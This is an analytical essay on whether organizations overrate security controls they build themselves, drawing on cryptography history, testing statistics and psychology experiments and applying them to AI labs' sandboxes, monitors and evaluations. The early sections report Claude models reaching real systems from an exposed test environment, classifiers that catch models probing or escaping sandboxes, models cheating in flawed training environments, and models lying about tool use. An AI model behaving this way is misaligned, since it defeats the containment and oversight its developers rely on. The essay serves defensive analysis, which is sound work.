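# Do organizations overrate the security controls they build themselves? The evidence, and what it means for AI labs

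## The claim and what would support it

A security control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a cipher, a firewall rule or a clerk who reads the access logs. Organizations buy many of their controls ready-made and build others themselves, and security engineers have long distrusted the self-built ones. In a May 2026 engineering article, *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, called it the oldest lesson in security that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself."

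The article is about AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. Anthropic keeps its agents inside several layers of protection. Some are standard parts that many companies use. These include gVisor, Google software that sits between a program and the host machine's operating system, and seccomp, a Linux feature that limits what a program may ask the operating system to do. Anthropic's engineers wrote other layers themselves, including a filter on outgoing traffic that later let data out. The company explains the difference by saying that the standard parts have "survived more adversarial attention than anything you'll build."

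That explanation has little to do with who wrote the code. Google built gVisor itself, but Anthropic still counts it among the strong layers because capable attackers have had years to try to break it.

A control can also be weak without being overrated. An organization is overconfident in a control when its belief that the control works is stronger than later tests justify. An organization that knows its own layer is the weak one, and treats it that way, has not overrated that layer. For example, before Anthropic let Claude run code in its chat product, it focused its review on the newer pieces its engineers had built around gVisor and seccomp, because it trusted those pieces less.

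### Three links

So the charge that organizations overrate the controls they build goes well beyond Anthropic's maxim. It joins three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People overvalue what they make. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect.
2. People who build a control think it safer than tests show it to be.
3. Organizations act on that belief by skipping outside checks.

People can value something they made without trusting it to work well. Someone may be fond of a shelf they put up, refuse to sell it for twice what it cost, and still keep their heavy books elsewhere. Experiments on the IKEA effect typically measure what people would pay for an object, which doesn't show whether the maker has misjudged how well it works.

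To show that builders trust their controls too much, a researcher needs to measure both how confident the builder was in a control and how well that control did when somebody else tested it. The researcher also needs a comparison group of people who bought their controls, because they might be just as overconfident. In that case, people overrate security controls in general, and building them adds nothing to the overconfidence.

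An organization's conduct could also support the claim, for example if it skips outside checks. An outside check is an examination by people who did not build the control and do not answer to those who did, such as an audit, an inspection, a published analysis or an attack by hired testers. A company may skip one because it feels sure of itself, but also because the check costs too much, the launch is next week, or nobody qualified is available. A record of missing checks is consistent with all of these reasons, so the useful evidence is memos, minutes and testimony that show why the checks were skipped.

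Even a confident statement can mislead outsiders about what people in the organization believe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons why AI developers' self-assessments fall short. Developers cannot fully foresee the risks of what they build, and commercial pressure can push safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Limited foresight produces sincere overconfidence, but commercial pressure can lead people who privately have doubts to produce the same reassuring paperwork. An outsider who sees only the paperwork will struggle to tell whether the people who wrote it believed it.

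### Who built it and who has checked it

Whether an organization built a control and whether outsiders have checked it are separate questions, and every combination of answers occurs in ordinary life.

| | Outsiders have checked it | No outsider has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| **The organization built it** | A bank's own payment app, which a hired firm tries to break into every year | A script that an IT department wrote to scramble customer records, and that only its writer has read |
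| **Others built it and many share it** | A published encryption standard that cryptographers have attacked for decades | A free website plug-in that thousands of shops install and nobody has reviewed |

Whether a control counts as checked is partly a matter of degree. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation in a broad sense, which measures or analyzes the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it. Either can be shallow or deep. They call any activity that involves one or both an assessment, and they define an audit as a systematic assessment by a qualified party that looks at records and technology as well as at what the company claims. Anthropic released the code of the sandbox in Claude Code, its programming agent, "so the boundary is auditable." Publishing source code lets outsiders check a self-built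 control, but it is not itself an assessment and does not show that anyone competent has made one.

Self-built security controls tend to get less outside scrutiny than shared ones. Attackers, academics and paid reviewers examine tools that thousands of organizations use, but not a script inside one company. Comparing the two kinds of control therefore mostly means comparing unchecked controls with checked ones.

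An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 20 in every 100 unchecked controls have a serious flaw, that 5 in every 100 checked controls do, and that these rates are the same whoever built the controls. Suppose also that outsiders have checked 10% of self-built controls and 90% of shared ones. A survey of 100 controls of each type would on average find 18.5 flawed ones among the self-built (90 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.05) and 6.5 among the shared (10 × 0.20 + 90 × 0.05). Self-built controls would look almost three times as bad. A manager who read the survey might decide to buy controls instead of building them, even though the whole difference came from the checking.

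People also make the opposite mistake of treating flaws in a self-built control as evidence that a bought one would have been better. If hired testers find ten holes in a login system that a company built itself, this shows that the system needed testing, but not that a bought system would have had fewer holes. Controls from elsewhere can also fail for lack of checking. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models reached real computer systems from a test environment that belonged to a third party, which had left it open to the internet by mistake (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

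### What AI labs build

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, rely on containment, monitoring and evaluation controls that they largely build themselves.

Containment uses controls outside the model to limit what an AI system can reach, regardless of what the model learned in training. The basic tool is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a program or AI agent runs. A sandboxed agent might be able to change the files in one project folder and nothing else on the machine. An egress control is a rule or device that limits which outside addresses the sandboxed system can contact. Without one, an agent that had read a file of passwords could send it anywhere. For example, commands run by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, have no network access by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains how a user who turns access on can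 list which domains to allow and which to refuse.

Monitoring means that people or software review what an AI system does, as it happens or afterwards. In August 2026 Anthropic described a classifier, a program that sorts behavior into categories, that checks models during tests for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it, or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Some monitoring is now very broad. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) describes monitoring of all internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including the reasoning the models write out as they work. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra in which the model calls tools.

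An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, together with the software that runs and scores it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a recent method that replays old conversations. OpenAI takes recent exchanges between users and an existing model, removes identifying details, deletes the model's last answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. Software then searches the new answers for bad behavior, such as lying about the use of a tool, and counts how often each kind occurs. OpenAI uses these counts to forecast how the model will behave after release. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered forecasts for 20 kinds of behavior in advance so that it could compare them with what users later encountered. The comparison can show that the forecasts were wrong, which is a strength in a test that a company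 builds itself, though OpenAI also makes the comparison. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Why labs write their own

The needs are new, for a start. An OpenAI engineer, David Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, gives an unusually full account of looking for an existing product and not finding one. In September 2025 Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run with no restrictions. Wiesen's team considered three tools that Windows already offers:

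- AppContainer isolates an application well, but it suits applications whose needs are known in advance. A coding agent may call on almost any program a developer has.
- Windows Sandbox opens a disposable virtual desktop. The agent needs to work on the user's actual files, and the home edition of Windows lacks the feature.
- Mandatory Integrity Control assigns trust levels to programs and files. Marking a project folder as low-trust would have let the agent write there, along with every other low-trust program on the machine.

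The team built its own instead. The first prototype discouraged network access by changing settings that most developer tools follow, but a program that ignored them could still reach the network. The next version runs the agent's commands under special Windows user accounts, and Windows Firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Microsoft wrote the accounts and firewall, while OpenAI wrote the programs that set them up and start each command under the right account. This counts as a self-built control even though bought components provide much of the protection, because an error in OpenAI's programs can make a sound firewall ineffective.

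Ready-made products for evaluation are also scarce. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in June 2026 that teams need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit their calls to model providers, and computers to host models. It said much of this is "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation." But AISI has offered Inspect, a free toolkit for running and scoring evaluations, since May 2024, and in June 2026 it released guidance and code for some of the infrastructure around it.

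Speed is another reason for a lab to build its own controls. Anthropic trains models partly in reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks that reward a model for success, and it checks these for flaws that would let the model cheat. Anthropic says its tools for this grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment, and that by spring 2026 it was still producing environments faster than it could vet them. A lab in that position writes whatever it needs next and moves on, because it isn't willing to wait for a supplier to notice the need, build a product and harden it.

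The last reason is secrecy, which affects who builds controls and who checks them. The replay method needs private conversations, so developers currently have better access to realistic test material than outside auditors do, as OpenAI acknowledges. Brundage and colleagues accept that much safety information is legitimately confidential, since some of it would help people break the safeguards. They propose giving auditors secure access to it. They also note that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

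A lab that did not overrate its own controls would still face these pressures. It would still write its own sandbox, and the sandbox would still be hard for outsiders to inspect. Labs' many self-built, lightly checked controls are therefore poor evidence that they overrate them. Better evidence would be a lab that declined an available outside check because it felt sure of the result.

### Kinds of evidence

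Probability theory can be used to work out how much confidence anyone should gain when a control passes a test that its own builder designed, but finding out how much confidence builders actually have takes observation. In experiments on making, researchers randomly assign people to assemble an object or receive a finished one. This isolates the effect of making, but the objects are rarely security controls. Studies of programmers are more relevant because researchers have people write security code, ask how safe they think it is, and then examine it. These studies directly measure the gap between belief and performance, but in individuals working for hours or days rather than organizations working for years.

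The record of home-made cryptography shows what happened when outsiders attacked ciphers that companies had designed for themselves. It omits ciphers that nobody tried to attack, so it gives no failure rate. When an organization scores its own security controls and an inspector then scores the same controls, the difference measures how much the organization as a whole overrates them, provided no contract or license depended on a high score. Breach investigators are the best source on why somebody skipped a check, because they can read the emails and interview the managers. But they investigate only after a failure, so their files omit organizations that skipped the same check without consequence. The incidents and outside reviews at AI labs concern exactly the controls at issue, but there are few of them, and the labs wrote many of the accounts themselves.

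## Why a builder's own tests are weak evidence

Cryptographers have long distrusted designers who vouch for their own ciphers, which are methods of scrambling messages so that only someone with the key can read them. Bruce Schneier (1998) wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer", can make a cipher that he himself can't break. It is hard to make one that nobody else can break, he wrote, and the only proof is years of attack by the best people in the field. In 2004 the writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law and extended it from ciphers to security systems in general.

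*Schneier's Law* (2011) traces the idea back to 1864, when the English mathematician Charles Babbage remarked that everyone with even a moderate knowledge of codebreaking felt sure of being able to build a cipher nobody else could read. Schneier's own point is narrower. He objects to designers who attack their own cipher, fail to break it, and treat that failure as evidence that nobody could succeed. The failure depends as much on the designer's skill as on the cipher. A reader of Schneier's post supplied an example from the manual for PGP, an email encryption program. PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, had devised a scheme in college that he thought would defeat any intelligence agency. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking.

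Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, had seen the same overconfidence in the French army. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), he complained that professors were recommending wartime ciphers that any practiced codebreaker could solve within an hour. He blamed this overconfidence largely on the neglect of codebreaking. France had closed the secret offices that opened and deciphered other people's mail, and hardly anyone still studied how ciphers fail.

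Kerckhoffs also listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern wording, in which security must depend only on the choice of key and everyone should treat the rest of the system as public knowledge. An organization that follows the principle can let outsiders examine its design without weakening it.

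### What a clean test is worth

A hypothetical example illustrates Schneier's law. Suppose half of all controls of some kind have a serious flaw, and the builder's test finds an existing flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 controls, the test catches 40 of the 50 flawed ones and misses 10. The 50 sound controls also pass, so 60 pass in total. A control that passes therefore has a 10 in 60, or 16.7%, chance of having a serious flaw.

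Now suppose the test finds only 20% of flaws. It misses 40 of the 50 flawed controls, 90 controls pass, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result is 40 in 90, or 44.4%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a serious flaw before the test and *d* is the chance that the test finds a flaw that exists, then

chance of a flaw after a clean test = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

A builder who thinks *d* is 0.8 when it is really 0.2 will therefore put the risk at 16.7% when it is 44.4%. The builder may be entirely honest and do the arithmetic correctly, yet still be overconfident by nearly 28 percentage points just from misjudging *d*. It would take eight independent clean tests with *d* = 0.2 to give as much assurance as one with *d* = 0.8.

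The chance of a flaw after a clean test also depends on *p*, the chance before testing. Schneier thought any amateur cipher was unlikely to be secure. If *p* is 0.95, a clean result from the good test still leaves a 79% chance of a flaw. For a routine control with *p* = 0.05, misjudging *d* by the same amount hardly matters, because the builder thinks the risk is 1% when it is about 4%.

### Why the builder's test misses so much

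Many flaws start as a wrong assumption, which the builder also makes when writing the tests. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities independently write the same missile-defense program. The program has to decide whether three radar points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle measured at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of these cases. Someone who hasn't thought of a case won't write a test for it, so for that flaw the *d* of the student's own tests is close to zero, however many tests the student writes.

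Tests can have a low *d* even when they don't share the programmer's assumptions. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated cases, which they considered a realistic amount of testing for this kind of software. Then they ran a million more. One accepted program sometimes read the wrong item in a list, which caused 1,297 failures in the million cases. A set of 200 random cases would miss a fault that rare about 77% of the time, so its *d* was about 0.23. Another fault caused 607 failures, so its *d* was about 0.11.

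In ordinary use, the second fault would show up about once in 1,650 cases, and perhaps nobody would mind. But an attacker who has worked out which inputs trigger it can cause the failure every time.

None of this shows that builders overestimate *d*, and Knight and Leveson found some evidence to the contrary. They asked the students to estimate how reliable their programs were, and 21 gave figures, from 75% to 100%. Most of the programs did better than the students had estimated, and all 27 succeeded on more than 99% of the million tests. This counts against the view that builders always overrate their work. It counts less against the claim about security, because the students were estimating how often their programs would work on ordinary inputs, with nobody trying to make them fail.

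### A second review by colleagues

Organizations usually try to remedy this by having a colleague check the control too. This helps less if the colleague misses the same things as the builder.

Suppose a second review, just as good, follows the good test above, with *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.8. If the two are independent, the second catches 8 of the 10 flawed controls that the first missed. That leaves 2 flawed controls among the 52 that pass, a risk of 3.8%. If the two have exactly the same blind spots, the second catches none of the 10 and the risk stays at 16.7%. A team can also overestimate both the quality and the independence of its reviews. If it believes it has two independent reviews at *d* = 0.8 but actually has two identical ones at *d* = 0.2, it will believe the risk is 3.8% when it is 44.4%.

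Real reviews fall somewhere between reviewers missing flaws independently and all missing the same ones. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the 27 student-written programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million test inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

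*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves that reviewers will tend to miss the same faults if some faults are harder to find than others, even if the reviewers don't talk to each other or think alike. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing any fault in the easier half and a 90% chance of missing any fault in the harder half. Each reviewer misses 50% of faults on average, so if their misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss 25%. But they will both miss an easy fault 1% of the time and a hard one 81% of the time, which averages 41%. In general, the share of faults that two reviews of the same kind both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across faults. The variance is never negative, so a calculation that assumes independence is either accurate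 or too optimistic.

With two different kinds of check, the extra term is a covariance, which is negative when one method is good at finding what the other misses. Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on simulated railway signaling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Twenty-seven computer science students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 did so by running tests.

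| Checks applied | Faults missed | Faults missed if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One code reading | 43% | – |
| One round of testing | 48% | – |
| Two code readings | 24% | 18% |
| One code reading and one round of testing | 19% | 21% |

Although testing was the weaker method, a code reading followed by testing left fewer faults than two code readings. Only 15% of the readers missed one fault, compared with 94% of the testers, while 81% of the readers missed another, compared with 28% of the testers. The exact percentages come from students with brief training and wouldn't apply to professional engineers. Still, a team that can add one more check has reason to choose a different method over having a second person repeat the first.

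AI models that write code repeat one another's mistakes too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 missile-defense task to AI coding agents and ran the 48 programs that passed the acceptance test on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems and had groups of three programs vote on each answer. Voting achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all three programs. Using different models helped, but their failures were still far from independent.

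### Do outsiders do any better?

Outsiders also have blind spots, and some are the same as the builder's. In the 1986 experiment, every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analyzed appeared in programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other people's programs. So an outside firm with the same training and checklist as a company's own engineers may miss many of the same faults they do.

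Outsiders can make the same mistakes as the builder, which is a good reason to choose ones who work differently. But a check doesn't have to be fully independent to be useful. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three of their programs, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131, even though the programs shared mistakes.

Builders often know their system far better than any outsider, and Schneier takes the builder's own analysis seriously. He helped design a cipher called Twofish, and wrote that its strength came less from the design than from the more than 1,000 hours the team had spent attacking it. They broke simplified versions and studied what happened when they changed parts. But he added that the team could do this work, and trust it, only because every member had already broken many other ciphers. Builders with that background can have a high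 *d*.

Knowing how a system is supposed to work is a different skill from finding ways to break it. Schneier also tells of an amateur who kept bringing a cipher to a cryptographer. Each time, the cryptographer broke it and the amateur patched the hole. Finally the cryptographer laid out three envelopes, each containing a different attack, and told the amateur to take one and not return before discovering the other two. The amateur never did, despite presumably knowing the cipher better than anyone else.

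The objection is partly right. A competent builder's tests provide some evidence, and an outsider who lacks the builder's knowledge may waste days rediscovering it. An organization can address this by sharing its design documents with the outsider. It can also estimate *d*, at least for the kinds of flaw it already knows about, by planting some in a copy of the system and counting how many its own testers find.

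### The case for secrecy

Another advantage of a self-built control is that attackers can't get a copy to practice on if nobody outside has seen it. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* (2008), an essay from a security research center at Purdue University, makes this case well, and its author had helped to popularize the slogan "no security through obscurity." Hiding a design makes an attacker work harder and forces them to probe the system, which gives the defenders a chance to notice. The essay concludes that secrecy does protect a system but should not be its primary protection. The protection from secrecy ends once the design becomes known.

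Schneier (2002) explained in *Crypto-Gram* that Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure if its design becomes known, but doesn't require anyone to publish the design. He thought publication was worthwhile if many people are able and willing to examine the design, and if others on the same side need to build similar things and can learn from it. Cryptography meets both conditions, but missile guidance doesn't meet the second, so he would keep it secret. He also thought that every extra secret makes a system more fragile. Organizations can change a leaked key in minutes, but may need years to replace a leaked design.

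Keeping quiet about a known flaw is harder to justify. In *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) cite a weakness in the internet's domain name system as an example of a flaw that attackers can learn about long before most defenders do. They think keeping it quiet probably delayed the cryptographic fix.

The model can show how secrecy and outside checking compare. Suppose the builder's test has *d* = 0.2, so that a clean result leaves a 44.4% risk of a flaw. An independent outside check with *d* = 0.8, if it also finds nothing, brings this down to 13.8%. Suppose too that attackers will find an existing flaw 60% of the time if the design is public and 30% of the time if it is secret. These figures are invented, and the chance that attackers break the control is then:

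| | No outside check | Clean outside check |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret design** | 13% | 4% |
| **Published design** | 27% | 8% |

Secrecy halves the risk in both columns, so the CERIAS essay is right that it helps. With these figures the outside check helps more, but secrecy would help more if it cut the attackers' chances to less than about a third. The benefit of secrecy would also last only until the design leaked, when the 13% risk would become 27%. Publishing a design that nobody then examines is the riskiest of the four choices.

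Risk is lowest when the builder hides the design from attackers but shows it to outside reviewers, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for AI labs. Two weeks of work by a hired reviewer won't match the years of attack that a published cipher attracts, so *d* may be well below 0.8. But most organizations couldn't get those years of free attention. Schneier warned that cryptographers will ignore secret algorithms inside obscure products and designs that unknown people post online. For a company's own firewall rules or login script, the realistic alternative to trusting the builder is to pay a reviewer.

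## Experiments on how people value what they made

Weak tests make builders overconfident only if they trust the results too much, and whether they do is a psychological question. Much of the psychological research on how people value what they make concerns cheap consumer goods. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) ran four experiments to test whether people value things more when they made them, and named the effect after the Swedish company whose furniture usually needs assembling.

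### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

In the simplest experiment, Norton and colleagues randomly assigned 52 people at an American university, mostly around 20 years old, either to assemble a plain black IKEA storage box from its instructions or to inspect a finished one. Everyone then bid for their box. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the box is worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents, a premium of 63%. The boxes were identical, so builders weren't bidding more for a design that suited them better.

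The origami experiment had 106 participants. People who folded a paper crane or frog bid an average of 23 cents to keep it. Others offered 5 cents for the same pieces, without knowing who had made them or what the makers had bid. Another group offered 27 cents for cranes and frogs folded by two research assistants with long experience of origami. The makers valued their amateur work almost as highly as other people valued expert work.

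A high bid might only mean that people don't want to part with something they made. To check this, Norton and colleagues had 14 more students fold cranes, bid on them, and guess what the average student at their university would bid. Their own bids averaged 19 cents and their guesses 21 cents. This is the paper's most direct evidence of mistaken belief, because the makers expected strangers to agree with them, and strangers in the main experiment had offered only 5 cents for similar work. But the group was very small, and nobody else bid on those cranes.

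In the Lego experiment, 118 students worked in pairs, and each student in a pair had a different set of 10 to 12 pieces. Some received their set already assembled, some built it, and some built it and then took it apart. Each student bid on both sets in the pair, and the higher bidder for each set paid their bid and took the set home.

| What the student did | Average bid on own set | Average bid on partner's set |
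|---|---|---|
| Received it assembled | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who built their set and left it assembled bid significantly more for it than for their partner's. Taking a set apart removed most of that difference, even though its owner could easily have rebuilt it.

In the last experiment, 39 people assembled storage boxes, but the researchers stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average, and those who were stopped bid 59 cents. Nobody in this experiment received a ready-made box for comparison, so part of that gap may reflect the convenience of having a finished box. People who described themselves as do-it-yourself types showed about the same premium for finishing as everyone else, though 39 people are too few to rule out a sizable difference.

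The extra value people place on what they make seems to depend on finishing it. Someone who finishes a box can see that it stands up and holds things. A programmer may feel just as satisfied when a new traffic filter runs without errors, but the filter could still let an attacker's data through.

### Why making something raises its value

One explanation is that people value things more when they have put effort into them. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) describes a 1959 experiment in which Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills put women through initiations before they joined a dull discussion group. The more embarrassing the initiation, the more highly the women rated the group. But effort can't fully explain the Lego results, because the students who built their sets and then took them apart did more work than those who only built them, but bid less.

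*Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012) proposed that people value a finished object because it proves their own ability. The study analyzed bids from 75 people who had either built a Lego car or received one already built. Builders bid $1.20 and the others bid 57 cents. Builders also scored higher on a measure that combined pride in the car with plans to show it off. Controlling for this score cut the effect of building by about half, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. Better mood did not explain the higher bids. Still, a builder who liked the car for some other reason might have felt prouder and also bid more, so this analysis can't establish that pride raised the bids.

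To address this problem, the next experiment changed how students felt about themselves before they saw a storage box. They ranked a list of values and wrote an essay about one of them. Writing about a deeply held value tends to reduce people's need to prove themselves. Among students who wrote about the value they ranked ninth, builders bid 72 cents and non-builders 46 cents. Among those who wrote about their most important value, builders bid 49 cents and non-builders 58 cents, a difference that was not significant. This supports the competence explanation, although the contrast between the two essay groups only just reached statistical significance.

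Mochon and colleagues also found that people were more eager to build things after a failure. They gave 75 people either four easy math problems or four very hard ones, then asked whether they would rather have a bookcase arrive assembled or put it together themselves. Of those given the hard problems, 58% chose to assemble it, compared with 33% of those given the easy ones. Nobody has shown that engineering teams behave this way, but if they do, a team that has just had an embarrassing failure may be especially inclined to build the replacement itself.

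Ownership is the other main explanation. People tend to ask more for things they own than others would pay, which economists call the endowment effect, and making something may lead people to feel that it is theirs. Pelled compared 13 experiments that measured this feeling. The premium was larger in experiments where making the object did more to increase people's sense of owning it, and this accounted for 44% of the variation between experiments. Pelled suggests that effort may matter mainly because it produces a sense of ownership. According to Pelled, earlier research on children aged three to six concluded that the children's idea of themselves mattered more than ownership. Pelled's analysis did not confirm this, but only four of the experiments measured how people felt about themselves.

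If people overvalue things because they own them, an organization may overvalue a control it built only slightly more than one it bought. A manager who chose a commercial firewall, fought for the budget and spent a month configuring it might be as attached to it as an engineer is to a firewall they wrote.

### How large and how general the effect is

Brunner, Gamm and Mill note in *MyPortfolio* (2022) that other researchers have found the same premium with wristbands and cooked meals. Pelled combined results from 31 research reports with 5,454 participants. On average, makers' valuations were 0.57 standard deviations higher than non-makers'. If valuations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen maker would value the object more than a randomly chosen non-maker about 66% of the time.

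That figure is probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish weak results. A standard correction for this reduced the average to 0.38, or about 61% of the time. The effect also varied a lot between experiments.

Pelled found an average effect of 0.56 for practical objects and 0.60 for things people buy for pleasure, so the practical nature of security controls doesn't seem to matter by itself. For digital products, the effect was 0.63 when people customized them and 0.29, not clearly different from zero, when they only assembled them. The 0.63 figure may be a poor guide to firewall rules, even though they are digital and their authors make many choices about them, because many of the customization experiments had people pick designs for things like T-shirts, watches and skis, where the choices were a matter of taste and had no effect on security. Pelled's list of items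 includes key chains, egg cups, milkshakes and paper planes, but no security tools.

Fink and Geldman (2017), in *The effects of consumer participation in product construction and design*, studied software, which is closer to security controls than storage boxes are. They made four versions of a mobile app to vary separately whether people constructed the app and whether they designed it before using it. Constructing the app made no difference to what people would pay for it, and designing it lowered the amount. Fink and Geldman argue that software differs from physical goods partly because people can judge it only by using it. This is one experiment with 80 people, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about storage boxes apply to code.

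### Attachment without overconfidence

Brunner and colleagues asked people how well something they had built would perform, which comes closer to measuring belief that a firewall works than willingness to pay for a box does. In their preregistered online experiment, each of 496 participants built one of two investment portfolios, assigned at random, by adjusting the mix of assets until it matched a set target for return and risk. The two portfolios contained the same assets in different proportions, and everyone received the same information about both.

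Participants then named the lowest price they would accept for each portfolio. They also estimated what it would pay out in a month and gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the result. An overconfident builder would have overestimated the payout or given too narrow a range.

People felt more attached to the portfolio they had built, and they said the work had been complex and had made them proud. But they valued it only 0.14% more than the other portfolio. That difference was indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out one much above half a percent. Their beliefs about the two portfolios' risk and return didn't differ significantly either. When Brunner and colleagues showed participants later gains and losses, participants were no more optimistic about their own portfolio and no less willing to sell it.

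This is good evidence that people can be proud of and attached to something they built without misjudging how it will perform. It may apply less to security controls, because the participants had unusually good information. Before valuing a portfolio, they saw a chart of possible payouts based on 216 months of real market returns, which left little room for wishful thinking. Someone who has just written a new sandbox has no comparable record of how it stands up to attackers. The participants also worked toward a target that somebody else had set, so they had no design decisions of their own to defend. Repeating the experiment without the chart would be a useful test of whether people need such evidence to judge their own work accurately.

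### From individuals to organizations

Mochon and colleagues think the IKEA effect contributes to "not invented here" syndrome, in which managers reject good ideas from elsewhere in favor of sometimes worse ideas from their own organization. They suggest that such managers sincerely believe their own ideas are better. They didn't test any managers, however, and the effect may be weaker in organizations because, as Norton and colleagues point out, each contributor to a shared product may feel less attached to it. Several engineers may have written a company's security control, and the executive who approves it may have written none of it.

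Engineers complained about "not invented here" syndrome long before psychologists ran experiments with storage boxes. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) describes it as a stable team's belief that it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field and that outsiders have nothing important to offer. Katz and Allen studied 50 project teams at one American company's research laboratory. The laboratory's professionals recorded whom they had talked to about work on one random day a week for 15 weeks. Seven department managers and two laboratory directors rated the projects they knew on a scale from 1 to 7. Katz and Allen sorted the teams into five groups of ten by how long members had been on the project.

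| Average time on the project | Average performance rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

None of the ten longest-serving teams was among the laboratory's better performers, and the engineers' ages did not explain the decline. Among teams whose members had averaged at least 2.5 years together, the longer-serving ones also talked less with professionals outside the company. Such a team could easily miss news of a new kind of attack.

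But the longer-serving teams also talked less among themselves, whereas Katz and Allen had predicted that a team convinced of its own superiority would rely more on its members. They suggest that people may instead have become specialized and settled into a routine. For teams developing products, reduced contact with the company's own divisions, such as manufacturing and marketing, explained more of the decline in performance than reduced contact with outside professionals did. Katz and Allen didn't ask the teams what they thought of outsiders' work, so their data show that long-serving teams became isolated and performed worse, but not that they were overconfident.

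In *Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (2016), Justin Berg, who studies organizations at Stanford, measured how accurately people judged their own work. He asked 339 circus professionals, including creators and managers, to forecast how well new acts would do with audiences, then checked the forecasts. According to CU Management, creators overestimated how well videos of their own acts would do, but they judged other creators' videos more accurately than managers did. They were also better than managers at seeing the value of unconventional acts.

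These circus performers were experts, unlike most people who fold paper cranes in experiments, and they judged other people's acts well, so ignorance of what audiences like probably doesn't explain why they overestimated their own. But making an act may not have caused the overestimate. Performers decide which acts to develop, and they presumably choose ones they already think will succeed. Pleasing an audience is also very different from stopping an attacker. If security engineers resemble circus performers in this respect, a control's builder should not have the final say on whether it works, and an engineer who builds similar controls elsewhere would be a better judge than the builder's manager.

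## Experiments with programmers who write security code

Unlike a bid for a storage box, a programmer's opinion that code is secure can be wrong, and several groups of researchers have compared such opinions with the code itself.

For *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) recruited 256 programmers through GitHub, a website where people share code. About three-quarters programmed for a living, and about three-quarters had no background in security. Each used one of five cryptographic libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for jobs such as encryption. The researchers made it clear that security mattered by asking the programmers to imagine an app for volunteers who document pollution and child labor in dangerous places, and whose devices might be confiscated and hacked.

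Some participants generated a secret key, stored it in a password-protected file and used it to encrypt text. Others did similar tasks with a pair of keys, one public and one private, and also had to write code to check a certificate, a digital document used to prove the identity of a website or other party. Reviewers judged whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure. They rated a solution insecure if it contained even one weak choice, such as an outdated cipher or a key that was too short. Only 22% of the participants given the certificate task produced working code for it, and none of that code was secure.

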